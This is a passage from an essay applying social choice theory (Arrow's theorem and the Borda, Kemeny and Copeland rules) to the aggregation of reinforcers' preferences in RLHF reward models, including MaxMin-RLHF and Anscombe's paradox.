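| A fixed ranking that the developer picks in advance | Yes | Pareto | s1 stays above s2 even if all 100 reinforcers prefer s2 |
| Dictatorship | No | The ban on dictators | One reinforcer overrules the other 99 |

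Plurality isn't in the table because it breaks Pareto as well as IIA, though only in one unusual case. If everyone ranks s3 first, s1 second and s2 third, neither s1 nor s2 gets any first-place votes, so plurality ties them even though everyone prefers s1 to s2.

The fixed ranking is anonymous because no reinforcer's judgments affect it, so anonymity alone guarantees little. The usual way of fitting a reward model is also anonymous. In Halpern and colleagues' formula, each comparison adds one term, and the term doesn't record who made the comparison. If two reinforcers swapped all their judgments, the fitted scores would stay the same. But someone who judges 1,000 pairs has more influence on the scores than someone who judges 100.

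Giving up equal treatment wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a developer has three reinforcers and gives them 30, 45 and 25 votes according to their expertise. If they hold the three rankings from Mishra's example, weighted majority voting produces the same cycle as before. The developer can prevent cycles by giving one reinforcer 51 of the 100 votes, but that person then decides every contest and is a dictator. Arrow's theorem rules out a dictator but doesn't require equal power, so Pareto, IIA and transitivity conflict under any rule without a dictator, however it divides power.

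Mishra's second argument uses Sen's liberal paradox. Sen showed in 1970 that no rule can accept every profile, satisfy Pareto, and give at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. Mishra infers that democratic RLHF cannot guarantee the private ethical preferences of more than one reinforcer.

### From "no rule" to "no unique rule"

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, not that several rules are equally good. A shopper who finds that no car has every feature on a list may still find one car better than the rest, because it lacks only a feature the shopper can easily do without.

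To conclude that there is no unique rule, we must also assume that people can reasonably disagree about which of Arrow's conditions to give up, or how far to weaken it. Mishra doesn't state this assumption. The paper does show two rules choosing different winners from the same ballots, which proves that more than one anonymous rule exists, but this proof doesn't require Arrow's theorem.

The theorem adds that nobody can settle such a disagreement by finding a rule that meets every condition. The disagreement alone doesn't show this, because one of the rules might be defective, or both might be and a better one might exist. With two outputs, for example, majority rule often disagrees with a rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees. But majority rule meets all of May's conditions, so anyone who accepts those conditions can choose it. With three or more outputs, Arrow's theorem implies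 that any rule a developer picks will break at least one condition, even a rule that nobody has invented yet.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes requires weakening IIA, and that this leaves many possible rules. I think the case for weakening IIA is even stronger for reward models, because their scores are transitive anyway and developers rarely have reason to overrule a unanimous panel. The main question is then what should replace IIA. Several theorems start from a plausible replacement and derive a single rule.

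### Borda from consistency

The mathematician and economist Peyton Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners that meets four conditions:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all outputs alike.
- Consistency: if two separate panels both choose an output, the merged panel chooses it too. More precisely, the merged panel chooses exactly the outputs that both panels chose, if there are any.
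- Faithfulness: if there is only one reinforcer, that person's favourite wins.
- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the outputs tie.

Anonymity isn't on the list because it follows from the other conditions.

The proof relies mostly on consistency. Young proved in a companion paper that a consistent rule which treats all people alike and all outputs alike must be a scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Let these points be a, b and c for first, second and third place. Suppose two reinforcers have opposite rankings, s1, s2, s3 and s3, s2, s1. Each pair of outputs is tied at one vote each, so by cancellation all three outputs must tie. But s1 and s3 each have a + c points, while s2 has 2b, so b must be halfway between a and c. Faithfulness requires first place to be worth the most, and a scoring rule with evenly spaced points that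 fall from first place to last is the Borda count. Plurality, which gives 1, 0 and 0 points, violates cancellation because s1 and s3 would get 1 point each and s2 would get 0.

### Kemeny from consistency and majorities

A defender of Condorcet will object that the Borda count can fail to choose an output that beats every other one head to head. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) showed that, given neutrality, only a rule proposed earlier by the mathematician John Kemeny keeps a version of consistency and still respects Condorcet winners.

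Kemeny's rule counts how many of the reinforcers' pairwise preferences each possible ranking contradicts, and picks the ranking with the fewest contradictions. In the 30/45/25 profile, the ranking s2, s3, s1 contradicts the 55 people who prefer s1 to s2, the 25 who prefer s3 to s2 and the 30 who prefer s1 to s3, for a total of 110 contradictions. The next best ranking, s1, s2, s3, has 140. Kemeny's rule therefore gives s2, s3, s1, the same order as Borda.

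Young and Levenglick's Condorcet condition forbids ranking an output directly above another that a majority prefers to it. If a vote between two adjacent outputs is tied, the rule must allow either order. Their consistency condition applies to whole rankings, so if two panels arrive at the same ranking, the merged panel should too. It doesn't apply when the panels agree on the winner but rank the other outputs differently.

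They also proved that this concession is unavoidable, because a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner cannot be consistent about winners. For example, we can add a second panel of 50 people to the original 100. In the new panel, 27 people rank the outputs s2, s1, s3 and 23 rank them s1, s2, s3, so s2 wins by simple majority. Kemeny's rule therefore chooses s2 for this panel, as it did for the first. But among all 150 people, s1 beats s2 by 78 to 72 and s3 by 80 to 70, so s1 is the Condorcet winner and Kemeny's rule chooses it. Borda's rule still chooses s2, by 197 points to 158.

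This matters to a developer who collects feedback in batches, or from two contractors. Under Kemeny's rule, both batches can favour the same answer while the combined data favours another. That can't happen under Borda, but in this case Borda overrules a majority of 78 to 72. I don't see a neutral way of deciding which is worse.

### Borda from a weaker independence condition

The two theorems so far replace IIA with conditions about merging panels. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2024) stays closer to Arrow and only weakens IIA. His condition, modified IIA, lets the collective order of two outputs depend only on how each person ranks them and how many other outputs that person places between them.

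Borda treats an output ranked between two others as evidence of a stronger preference between those two, and Maskin offers an argument for this. Suppose we know that someone values three outputs, s1, s2 and s3, at 10, 6 and 0, but not which output has which value. If s3 is in the middle of their ranking, the gap between s1 and s2 is 10. If s3 is first, the gap is 6, and if it is last, the gap is 4. The same comparison works for any three values, as long as we have no prior reason to treat one output differently from the others.

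Modified IIA still prevents the kind of vote splitting that IIA is meant to prevent in elections. Plurality violates even this weaker condition. In the 30/45/25 profile, s1 overtakes s2 under plurality if the 25 reinforcers who rank s3 first move it to last place, although they still rank s1 directly above s2. Under Borda, s2 leads by 35 points before and after the change.

Mishra's example turns out to be a case where a much shorter list of conditions is enough. Everyone in it holds one of three rankings, which form a Condorcet cycle. Suppose the developer knew in advance that only these three could occur, but not how many people would hold each. Maskin's argument then runs as follows:

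1. If the three blocs are equal, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie. In that profile, two thirds of the reinforcers prefer s1 to s2.
2. By IIA and anonymity, the order of s1 and s2 can depend only on the share of people who prefer s1. So the two outputs tie whenever that share is two thirds.
3. By positive responsiveness, s1 goes above s2 if the share is larger than two thirds, and below it if the share is smaller.
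4. The same threshold applies to s2 against s3, and to s3 against s1.

The actual shares are 55%, 75% and 70%, so s2 ranks above s1, s2 ranks above s3, and s3 ranks above s1. This gives the Borda order s2, s3, s1.

This argument uses Arrow's original IIA, which is equivalent to the modified version when only these rankings can occur. Neutrality here means that rotating the three names rotates the result, since swapping just two names would produce ballots from outside the cycle. The result doesn't violate Arrow's theorem, because the rule no longer has to handle every profile. Equal treatment, IIA and two other mild conditions give the example a unique answer, even though it was meant to show the lack of a unique rule. However, a developer could hardly know in advance that the other rankings won't occur.

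To cover all possible rankings, Maskin assumes modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, ranking consistency and continuity. Ranking consistency requires that if several groups reach the same complete ranking without ties, its top output also comes top when the groups merge. Instant runoff, Copeland and Kemeny all meet this condition, which is much weaker than Young's consistency. Continuity requires the collective order to pass through a tie before two outputs swap places. Only the Borda count meets all six conditions, which together imply Pareto and the absence of a dictator. Nearly all familiar rules meet every condition except modified IIA, so that condition separates Borda from the rest.

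Maskin's proof treats the voters as a continuum, but a developer has a finite number of reinforcers. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a condition against oversensitivity to small changes in preferences. With four or more outputs, fewer conditions can be enough. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and Pareto suffice, for finite groups too, if the rule has to handle every profile.

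With three outputs, these conditions do not single out Borda. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet all of the conditions, and positive responsiveness as well, but differ from Borda. This is why Maskin needs ranking consistency.

### Is modified IIA the right replacement?

The main weakness of modified IIA, at least for language models, is that it allows near-copies to change the winner. It permits the reversal described earlier, in which the Borda winner changes from s1 to s2 when s3, a slightly worse copy of s2, is added.

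Here we have a reason to treat s3 differently, so the argument about gaps no longer applies. Maskin replies that society usually adopts a rule long before anyone knows what the options will be. At that point no option stands out, and an output ranked between two others indicates, on average, a stronger preference between those two. This seems right, but a developer can often recognise a rewording when it appears, and then has better information than the average.

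Coherent IIA weakens IIA in a different direction. It roughly allows other outputs to cancel a majority's verdict only when majorities form cycles. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, show that Split Cycle is the only method that satisfies Coherent IIA and five more widely accepted conditions. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and lets the remaining majorities stand. In the 30/45/25 profile, it discards the 55 to 45 win of s1 over s2. Then s2 defeats s3 and s3 defeats s1, but neither s1 nor s2 defeats the other. So s2 wins, but the defeats aren't transitive, and a developer would need a further step to turn them into scores.

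All four results select s2 in that profile, so it can't tell them apart. The 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues can:

| Result | Conditions | Rule | Winner with 23 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, 1974 | Neutrality, consistency about winners, faithfulness, cancellation | Borda | C |
| Young and Levenglick | Neutrality, consistency about rankings, Condorcet condition | Kemeny | B |
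| Maskin | Every profile allowed, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, ranking consistency, continuity | Borda | C |
| Holliday and Pacuit | Coherent IIA and five others | Split Cycle | B |

None of these researchers is proposing to give some voters more weight than others. They reach different rules because they disagree about when a third option should matter and when a majority should prevail. This is good evidence for the premise that Mishra's argument needs, and with that premise added I think the claim of non-uniqueness is correct. It is a claim about the current state of a debate, though, and not a mathematical result. If people came to agree on one of these lists, there would be a unique rule, and Arrow's theorem would still be true. (Allowing a rule to choose at random among outputs leads to yet another uniqueness theorem.)

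The right list may also depend on what the vote is for. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) recommend Condorcet methods for elections over plurality, runoffs and ranked-choice voting, partly because voters' feelings about a third candidate shouldn't matter when the serious choice is between two others. That reason is close to the principle Maskin relaxes in the Borda paper, though he and Foley don't compare Condorcet methods with Borda. The two positions are compatible if strength of preference should count in some decisions and not in others, and Maskin allows that it may have no place in political elections.

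In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) likewise argue that which conditions are desirable in training depends greatly on the context, and they warn against the naive conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable. A developer could reasonably use Borda for prompts about tone, where a mild preference should perhaps yield to a strong one, and Kemeny's rule for prompts about abortion, where reinforcers might expect something closer to an election.

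## How does this differ from a minority being outvoted?

Any vote that isn't unanimous leaves someone on the losing side, which is clear without Arrow's theorem. Mishra anticipates this objection and replies that the theorem raises a different problem: "no unique voting rule exists even when deciding what the majority preference is". This reply is correct for some preference profiles but not all.

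### When the majority's preference is clear

Suppose there are only two outputs, and 55 of 100 reinforcers prefer s1 while 45 prefer s2. The 45 may have good reasons to dislike the result, but they can't dispute that more people prefer s1, and a developer who trains towards s1 can give them that explanation.

With three outputs and the 30/45/25 profile, the developer has no such answer:

| Output chosen | Majority that prefers another output | Reinforcers who rank the chosen output last |
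| --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 70 prefer s3 | 45 |
| s2 | 55 prefer s1 | 25 |
| s3 | 75 prefer s2 | 30 |

Whichever output the developer chooses, there is another that more than half of the reinforcers would prefer. If the developer switches to that one, a different majority would prefer yet another output.

These majorities prefer another output, but they don't necessarily think the chosen one is bad. The 55 people who prefer s1 to s2 include 30 who rank s2 second, and they may like it almost as much as s1. All three outputs could be excellent, in which case the cycle does little harm, but we can't tell from rankings alone whether they are.

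A cycle doesn't remove the ordinary minority complaint either. If the developer picks s2, 55 people can object that a majority preferred s1, and 25 of those 55 can add that they got their last choice.

Mishra's sentence also needs a qualification. Even in a cycle, each head-to-head majority is a fact, such as the 75 people who prefer s2 to s3. The profile lacks only a Condorcet winner, which is an output that beats each of the others head to head. If we add a fourth output that everyone ranks last, the majority clearly rejects it, although the cycle among the other three remains. If there is no cycle and no pairwise tie, there is always a Condorcet winner, and it has a strong claim to be the majority's preference, although some voting rules do not select it. So the problem Mishra describes is most serious in cycles, and how much it matters for training depends partly on how often cycles occur.

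### Anscombe's paradox

A majority can have grounds for complaint even when the result of every vote is undisputed. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five people who vote on three questions. For a language model, each question could be a prompt with two possible outputs.

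| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Times on the winning side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | |

Yes wins every question, but three of the five people lose on two of the three questions. If those three care equally about all the questions, they would prefer a model that always gave the minority's answer. In a vote between that model and one that always gave the majority's answer, the minority's answers would win by 3 to 2.

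This happens because the wins are unevenly spread. Of the 15 votes, 9 are on the winning side, the most possible with any set of answers, but two people cast 6 of those 9.

The example also contains a cycle, although no cycle is possible on any one question. Suppose a developer starts with a model that answers no to all three questions, then changes the answers to yes one at a time. Each change wins by 3 to 2, because a majority prefers yes on that question. But after the third change, three of the five people prefer the original model to the new one. So none of the eight possible models is a Condorcet winner.

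Baharav and colleagues prove that if everyone gives the questions the same weights, only a model that follows the majority on every question can be a Condorcet winner. They also prove that checking whether that model is a Condorcet winner is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in all cases. They see a benefit in this, because a model that would beat it is also hard to find, so a developer has less reason to fear that someone will propose one.

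#### When the paradox can't occur

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) lists several conditions that prevent the paradox. Under the simplest, Wagner's rule of three-fourths, the paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes. To see why, suppose more than half of the people lose on more than half of the questions. Then more than a quarter of all individual votes are on the losing side, so the winning side averages less than three quarters. In the example it averages 60%.

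The rule offers little reassurance about contested prompts, because majorities on them are narrow. It also doesn't protect a permanent minority. If 75 reinforcers agree about everything and the other 25 always disagree with them, the winning side averages exactly three quarters of the vote, and the same 25 people lose every time.

The paradox also cannot occur if every two people disagree on less than about 41% of the questions. Persons 1 and 2 don't meet this condition, because they disagree on two questions out of three.

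#### A possible repair

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also prove that there is always a set of answers that agrees with the majority on more than half of the questions and survives a final vote, meaning that at least as many people support it as oppose it. In the example, the developer can change the third answer to no. Persons 1, 2, 4 and 5 then each agree with two answers out of three, so the new model has four supporters and one opponent.

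The opponent is person 3, who now loses on every question. The developer has also overruled a majority on question 3, and could equally have overruled the one on question 1 or question 2 instead. So the repair satisfies most people by leaving a minority of one worse off, and the votes don't determine who that should be.

All of this assumes that people care equally about each question. If persons 1, 2 and 3 each care more about the question they won than about the other two combined, all five are content with three yes answers. The repair may also fail when people have different priorities. Baharav and colleagues construct cases with only two sets of priorities in which every set of answers that survives the final vote differs greatly from the majority's answers. A developer therefore can't tell from a tally of wins and losses whether most people have reason to complain.

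### Protecting the people who lose

A remedy for an outvoted minority does not necessarily help identify what the majority wants. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) adapts and extends an example from Mackie in which nine guests at a reception have to share one kind of drink. There are six drinks to choose from. Five guests are from the business school and rank beer first and coffee second. The other four are teetotal theologians, who rank coffee first and beer last. Beer wins a majority vote by 5 to 4, but the Borda count chooses coffee by 40 points to 25, because the theologians rank four other drinks between coffee and beer.

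Mackie uses the example to defend rules like Borda that violate IIA. Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians also rank them below beer. Beer now wins even under Borda, by 61 to 56, so the theologians still have nothing to drink.

In Dowding's view, we sympathise with the theologians because their refusal to drink alcohol deserves more weight than any vote with equal weights can give it, not because the vote misread the general will. The liberal solution is to give them a special right and take the matter out of the ordinary vote. A developer could similarly prohibit some outputs, such as slurs against a particular group, however the reinforcers vote.

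#### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect the losing group through the training objective instead. Their method has two stages:

1. The developer fits several reward models, one for each group of reinforcers. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats.
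2. At each step of training, the developer finds the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest expected score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

The researchers first tested a single reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate human annotators from two groups with different tastes, and varied the relative sizes of the groups. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

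| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as soon as one group is twice as large as the other. At that ratio and above, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model by each group's standards. Across three pairs of groups, a single reward model trained on a 10:1 split produced win rates of 45% to 46% for the minority. With MaxMin, the minority's win rates were 56% to 60%, and the majority did slightly better too.

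This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The MaxMin models seem to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 split. That model had win rates of 52% to 54% for the same groups, which reduces the advantage to between 2 and 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, and both the annotators and the judge were GPT-4. The test shows that the method can work when groups have sharply different tastes, but it is weak evidence about human reinforcers.

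Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem is about outvoted minorities, although they describe it as an impossibility result. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, so it serves a group worse the smaller that group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. The theorem doesn't require a cycle or any doubt about what most people want.

MaxMin can also go against a very large majority. Suppose 99 reinforcers value s1 at 10 and s2 at 6, while one person, who forms a separate group, values s1 at 2 and s2 at 5. MaxMin ranks s2 higher because its lowest value is 5, while the lowest for s1 is 2. That may be the right decision if s1 would seriously harm the one person, but the majority prefers s1.

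The method doesn't settle Mishra's example either. Each of the three outputs is one bloc's last choice, so on rankings alone they tie for how badly they treat the worst-served group. To break the tie, the developer would have to know how much each bloc dislikes its last choice, on a scale that allows comparisons between blocs. Minimax and Kemeny's rule need only the rankings, and both pick s2, but this leaves 25 people with their last choice.

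### Can one model fail every group?

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining conflicting moral views can produce a model that is misaligned with everyone. This would be worse than a cycle or an outvoted minority. In Mishra's example, by contrast, some bloc gets its first choice whichever output the developer picks.

In their setup, each cultural group judges every possible action in a situation as acceptable or unacceptable. A model is universally aligned if it only takes actions that every group accepts. Their first proposition is that no model can be universally aligned if the groups disagree about whether some action is acceptable and the model must always take an action that at least one group accepts.

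As stated, the proposition doesn't follow. Suppose one group accepts both a blunt answer and a tactful one, while another accepts only the tactful one. The groups disagree about bluntness, but a model that is always tactful satisfies both. The proposition needs the stronger assumption that no single action is acceptable to all the groups. This is plausible for some moral questions, but it doesn't hold for many disagreements.

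The claim that the model fails every group depends on an assumption the paper calls strict intolerance, under which each group accepts exactly one action and no two groups accept the same one. The paper then assumes that a fair model would choose each of these actions equally often. With three groups, each gets an unacceptable action two thirds of the time, so the model is misaligned with all three.

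This argument depends mainly on the even split. A model that always took the first group's action would be aligned with that group. It would also satisfy one group per answer on average, as the even split does, so a developer who only wants to maximise that average has no reason to prefer the even split. The paper attributes the even split to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about strategic voting and doesn't imply it. A developer might still choose the even split because it treats the groups alike, and equal treatment would then mean failing everyone some of the time.

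A softer version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a value of 0.1, and is satisfied if the average is at least 0.5. If one model takes turns equally between two groups' favourites, the average is 0.55 and both groups are satisfied. With three groups, the average falls to 0.4 and none is satisfied. Each group's average keeps falling as more groups are added.

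Another remedy for this failure is to stop using one model for everyone. Mishra recommends moves in this direction, as do Habib and colleagues. If each group had its own model, the conflict between groups would disappear, although people within a group could still disagree.

### Does the majority have a will?

Political scientists have debated a broader form of Mishra's claim for decades. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that elections can't reveal the will of the people. A Cato Institute review, *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, gives Riker's definition of populism as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

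Dowding separates two arguments that Riker made against this view. The first is that reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same ballots, and Arrow's theorem leaves no single correct rule for combining them. The result therefore depends on the rule as much as on the voters. Riker called results arbitrary for this reason, not because he thought they were random.

Riker's second argument is that under any voting rule, someone may have manipulated the result by controlling the options or by voting insincerely, so we can't learn from the result what people really wanted. This answers the populist reply that a society only needs to adopt one sensible rule and treat its winner as the people's will. Mishra's suggestion that all developers agree on one voting rule resembles this reply.

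The second argument draws on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Patty and Penn (2015) explain alongside Arrow's in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*. The theorem applies to any rule that always picks a single winner, accepts every profile of voters' preferences, and allows at least three possible outcomes. Unless such a rule always follows one person's first choice, a voter can gain in some profile by misreporting their preferences.

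#### Replies to Riker

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that votes can express judgments about the common good. On this view, the test of a voting rule is how reliably it finds the right answer, and Arrow's theorem doesn't show that voting is unreliable. The reply works well where Condorcet's jury theorem may apply, but it is less helpful for questions with no correct answer.

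Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) attacks Riker's premises instead. Mackie denies that a good voting rule has to satisfy IIA, and also disputes Riker's historical examples. According to the publisher's summary, the book examines every serious empirical example of cycling and instability, including Riker's claim that manipulation of the political agenda led to the American Civil War, and finds almost all of them wrong.

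Dowding considers the historical work the best part of the book and finds the theory less persuasive. The reception example shows that Borda has no obvious claim to represent the general will, though there may be good reasons to prefer it. Dowding does accept two of Mackie's logical points. First, if we sometimes can't tell whether a vote was honest, it doesn't follow that we never can. Second, people who manipulate an agenda need a good idea of what the voters prefer, so Riker can't hold both that manipulation is everywhere and that nobody can know voters' preferences.

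The historical evidence only partly carries over to training. Mackie thinks agenda manipulation rarely succeeds because professional politicians are too shrewd to fall for it, but reinforcers typically see only a few outputs at a time and don't choose which ones. If a developer used Borda and added near-copies of a favoured output, the reinforcers would have little chance of noticing. But they would also find it hard to vote strategically, since they know so little about the other ballots.

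Riker's defence of democracy applies even less well to RLHF. He thought that even if voting can't express a popular will, it is still valuable because it lets people remove bad officials. Reinforcers have no comparable power over a developer. If Riker were right about the popular will, RLHF would have a weaker claim to be democratic than an ordinary election.

#### Giving reasons for a choice

Patty and Penn think both Riker and his critics are wrong. They argue, against the critics, that the impossibility theorems matter in practice because any institution that has to reconcile competing goals faces the same problem. Unlike Riker, they think this problem is why democratic government is needed, and that a group can make a legitimate choice even when majorities form a cycle. They think a choice is legitimate because of the reasons decision-makers can give for it.

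In Mishra's example, a developer could defend s2 by pointing out that its worst defeat, 55 to 45, is narrower than the worst defeat of either other option, and that fewer people rank it last. A reinforcer who prefers s1 could dispute whether those are good reasons, and might answer that s1 wins an instant runoff.

Riker's argument seems right about cycles, but it doesn't support his general conclusion. When 55 people prefer s1 and 45 prefer s2, the majority's preference is clear, so the losers' complaint has to be about fairness or rights. In the 30/45/25 profile, there is no output that the majority wants, so a developer who claimed to have trained on the majority's preference would be wrong whichever output the model learned to give. Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare in politics wouldn't help in that case, because the developer would still have to choose. Patty and Penn's approach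 is more useful there, although even with a good reason for choosing s2, 25 people would still get the output they like least.

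## Which voting rule does standard training already apply?

Under idealised conditions, the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. A common way of preparing the data changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland.

### The fitted scores follow the Borda order

Fitting starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores match people's choices. When a reinforcer prefers output y to output y′, that comparison adds this amount to the loss:

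log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The amount is 0.69 if the two outputs have equal scores, 0.13 if y's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 if y's score is 2 lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total.

Suppose that every reinforcer has compared every pair of outputs to one prompt, and that each output can take any score independently of the others. For two outputs y and z, let p be the share of reinforcers who prefer y to z, and let q be the share that the scores predict. Raising the score of y slightly makes the judgments in favour of y add less to the loss and the judgments against it add more. Differentiating the loss shows that the net change from this pair, per reinforcer and per unit of score, is q − p.

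At the minimum, no small change in the score of y can reduce the loss. The differences must therefore cancel out over all of y's opponents:

sum of q over all opponents = sum of p over all opponents

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of reinforcers. So the fitted scores must predict each output's total vote correctly, even though they can mispredict every contest.

It remains to show that scores and Borda totals rank the outputs in the same order. Let f(t) be the sum of the vote shares that the formula predicts for an output with score t against each output on the list. For y, this includes a contest against itself, which counts as a tie and adds one half, so f(r(y)) equals y's Borda total plus one half. The same function f applies to every output and increases with t, so the output with the higher Borda total must have the higher score.

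In Mishra's 30/45/25 profile, solving these equations gives scores of about 0.27 for s2, −0.07 for s3 and −0.20 for s1, which is the Borda order.

| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s2 over s1 | 45% | 61.6% |
| s2 over s3 | 75% | 58.4% |
| s3 over s1 | 70% | 53.4% |

All three predictions are far off, and the first gets the majority wrong. But the totals are the same in both columns, at 120 for s2, 95 for s3 and 85 for s1.

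Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual totals to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for rating tournament players in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All three versions assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009.

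Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They describe the problem as one of hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice. A reward model that receives only the outputs has to combine judgments from all these contexts, and they prove that it does so by Borda count.

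Developers often add a penalty for large scores. Without it, an output that everyone ranks first would have no best score, because raising its score would always reduce the loss. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with the penalty, an output's actual average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus a constant times its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking outputs by score still gives the Borda order.

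### A majority favourite that loses

The Borda count can reject an output that most people rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three other people rank them blue, red, green.

Blue is the first choice of 60% of the group, and it beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. But red gets 2 points from each of the first two people and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 7. Blue gets 2 points from each of three people and none from the rest, for a total of 6, and green's total is 2.

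If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these votes and set green's score at 0, red scores about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this result counterintuitive and think an aligned model should return blue. One could reply, following Maskin's defence of Borda, that the two people who prefer red may care more about the choice, because they also rank green above blue. Either answer could be reasonable, but a developer who trained on these votes could not truthfully say that the model had learned the majority's preference.

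The last stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, the final model's probability for each output is its starting probability times e^(βr), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The less the developer penalises drift from the starting model, the larger β is. If the three colours start out equally likely, β = 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, red gets more than 95%.

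Training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that follows the Borda order, so red's is multiplied by more than blue's. But blue can remain the most common answer after training if the starting model strongly favours it.

Red wins here because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Borda tends to reward outputs like this, and its critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency may be one reason, apart from any deliberate safety training, why some models feel like a "safe average". This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the theorem how much of a real model's blandness comes from the loss.

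### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) compares training with a reward model to finding the winner under a different voting rule, Copeland's. The comparison fits one common way of preparing the data.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several judgments of a pair, keep only the majority's pick and discard the rest as noise. If a developer does this for every pair before fitting, an output's share of each contest is either 100% or 0%. Its total is then the number of contests it wins, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the proof above is unchanged, so the fitted scores follow the Copeland order.

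In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none. So the developer can change the winner from red to blue by taking the majority in each contest before fitting, instead of fitting all the votes. This can fairly be called data cleaning if the minority votes are mistakes, but it is a change of voting rule if they express deliberate disagreement.

Majority labels also omit the size of each majority. In the 30/45/25 profile, where Copeland returns a three-way tie, a model fitted to these labels gives all three outputs the same score. It then predicts an even split between s2 and s3, although 75% of the reinforcers prefer s2. Fitting to every vote instead produces a ranking in that profile, though the fit is poor.

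When each comparison has only one label, there is no majority to take. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That result must rely on further assumptions as well. Suppose that for each pair of colours, we pick one of the five people at random and record only that person's choice:

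- Red always beats green. It also beats blue 40% of the time, and then it has the top score.
- Blue beats both of the others only 36% of the time.
- In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so the three scores are equal.

If the developer collects many such labels for each pair and keeps them all, the shares approach their true values and red wins, as in the Borda theorem.

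### One score and the features behind it

The standard fit meets Arrow's domain and non-dictatorship conditions. Its scores always produce a transitive ranking, but this can reduce accuracy.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of people prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. As in Mishra's example, no set of scores can match all three majorities. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

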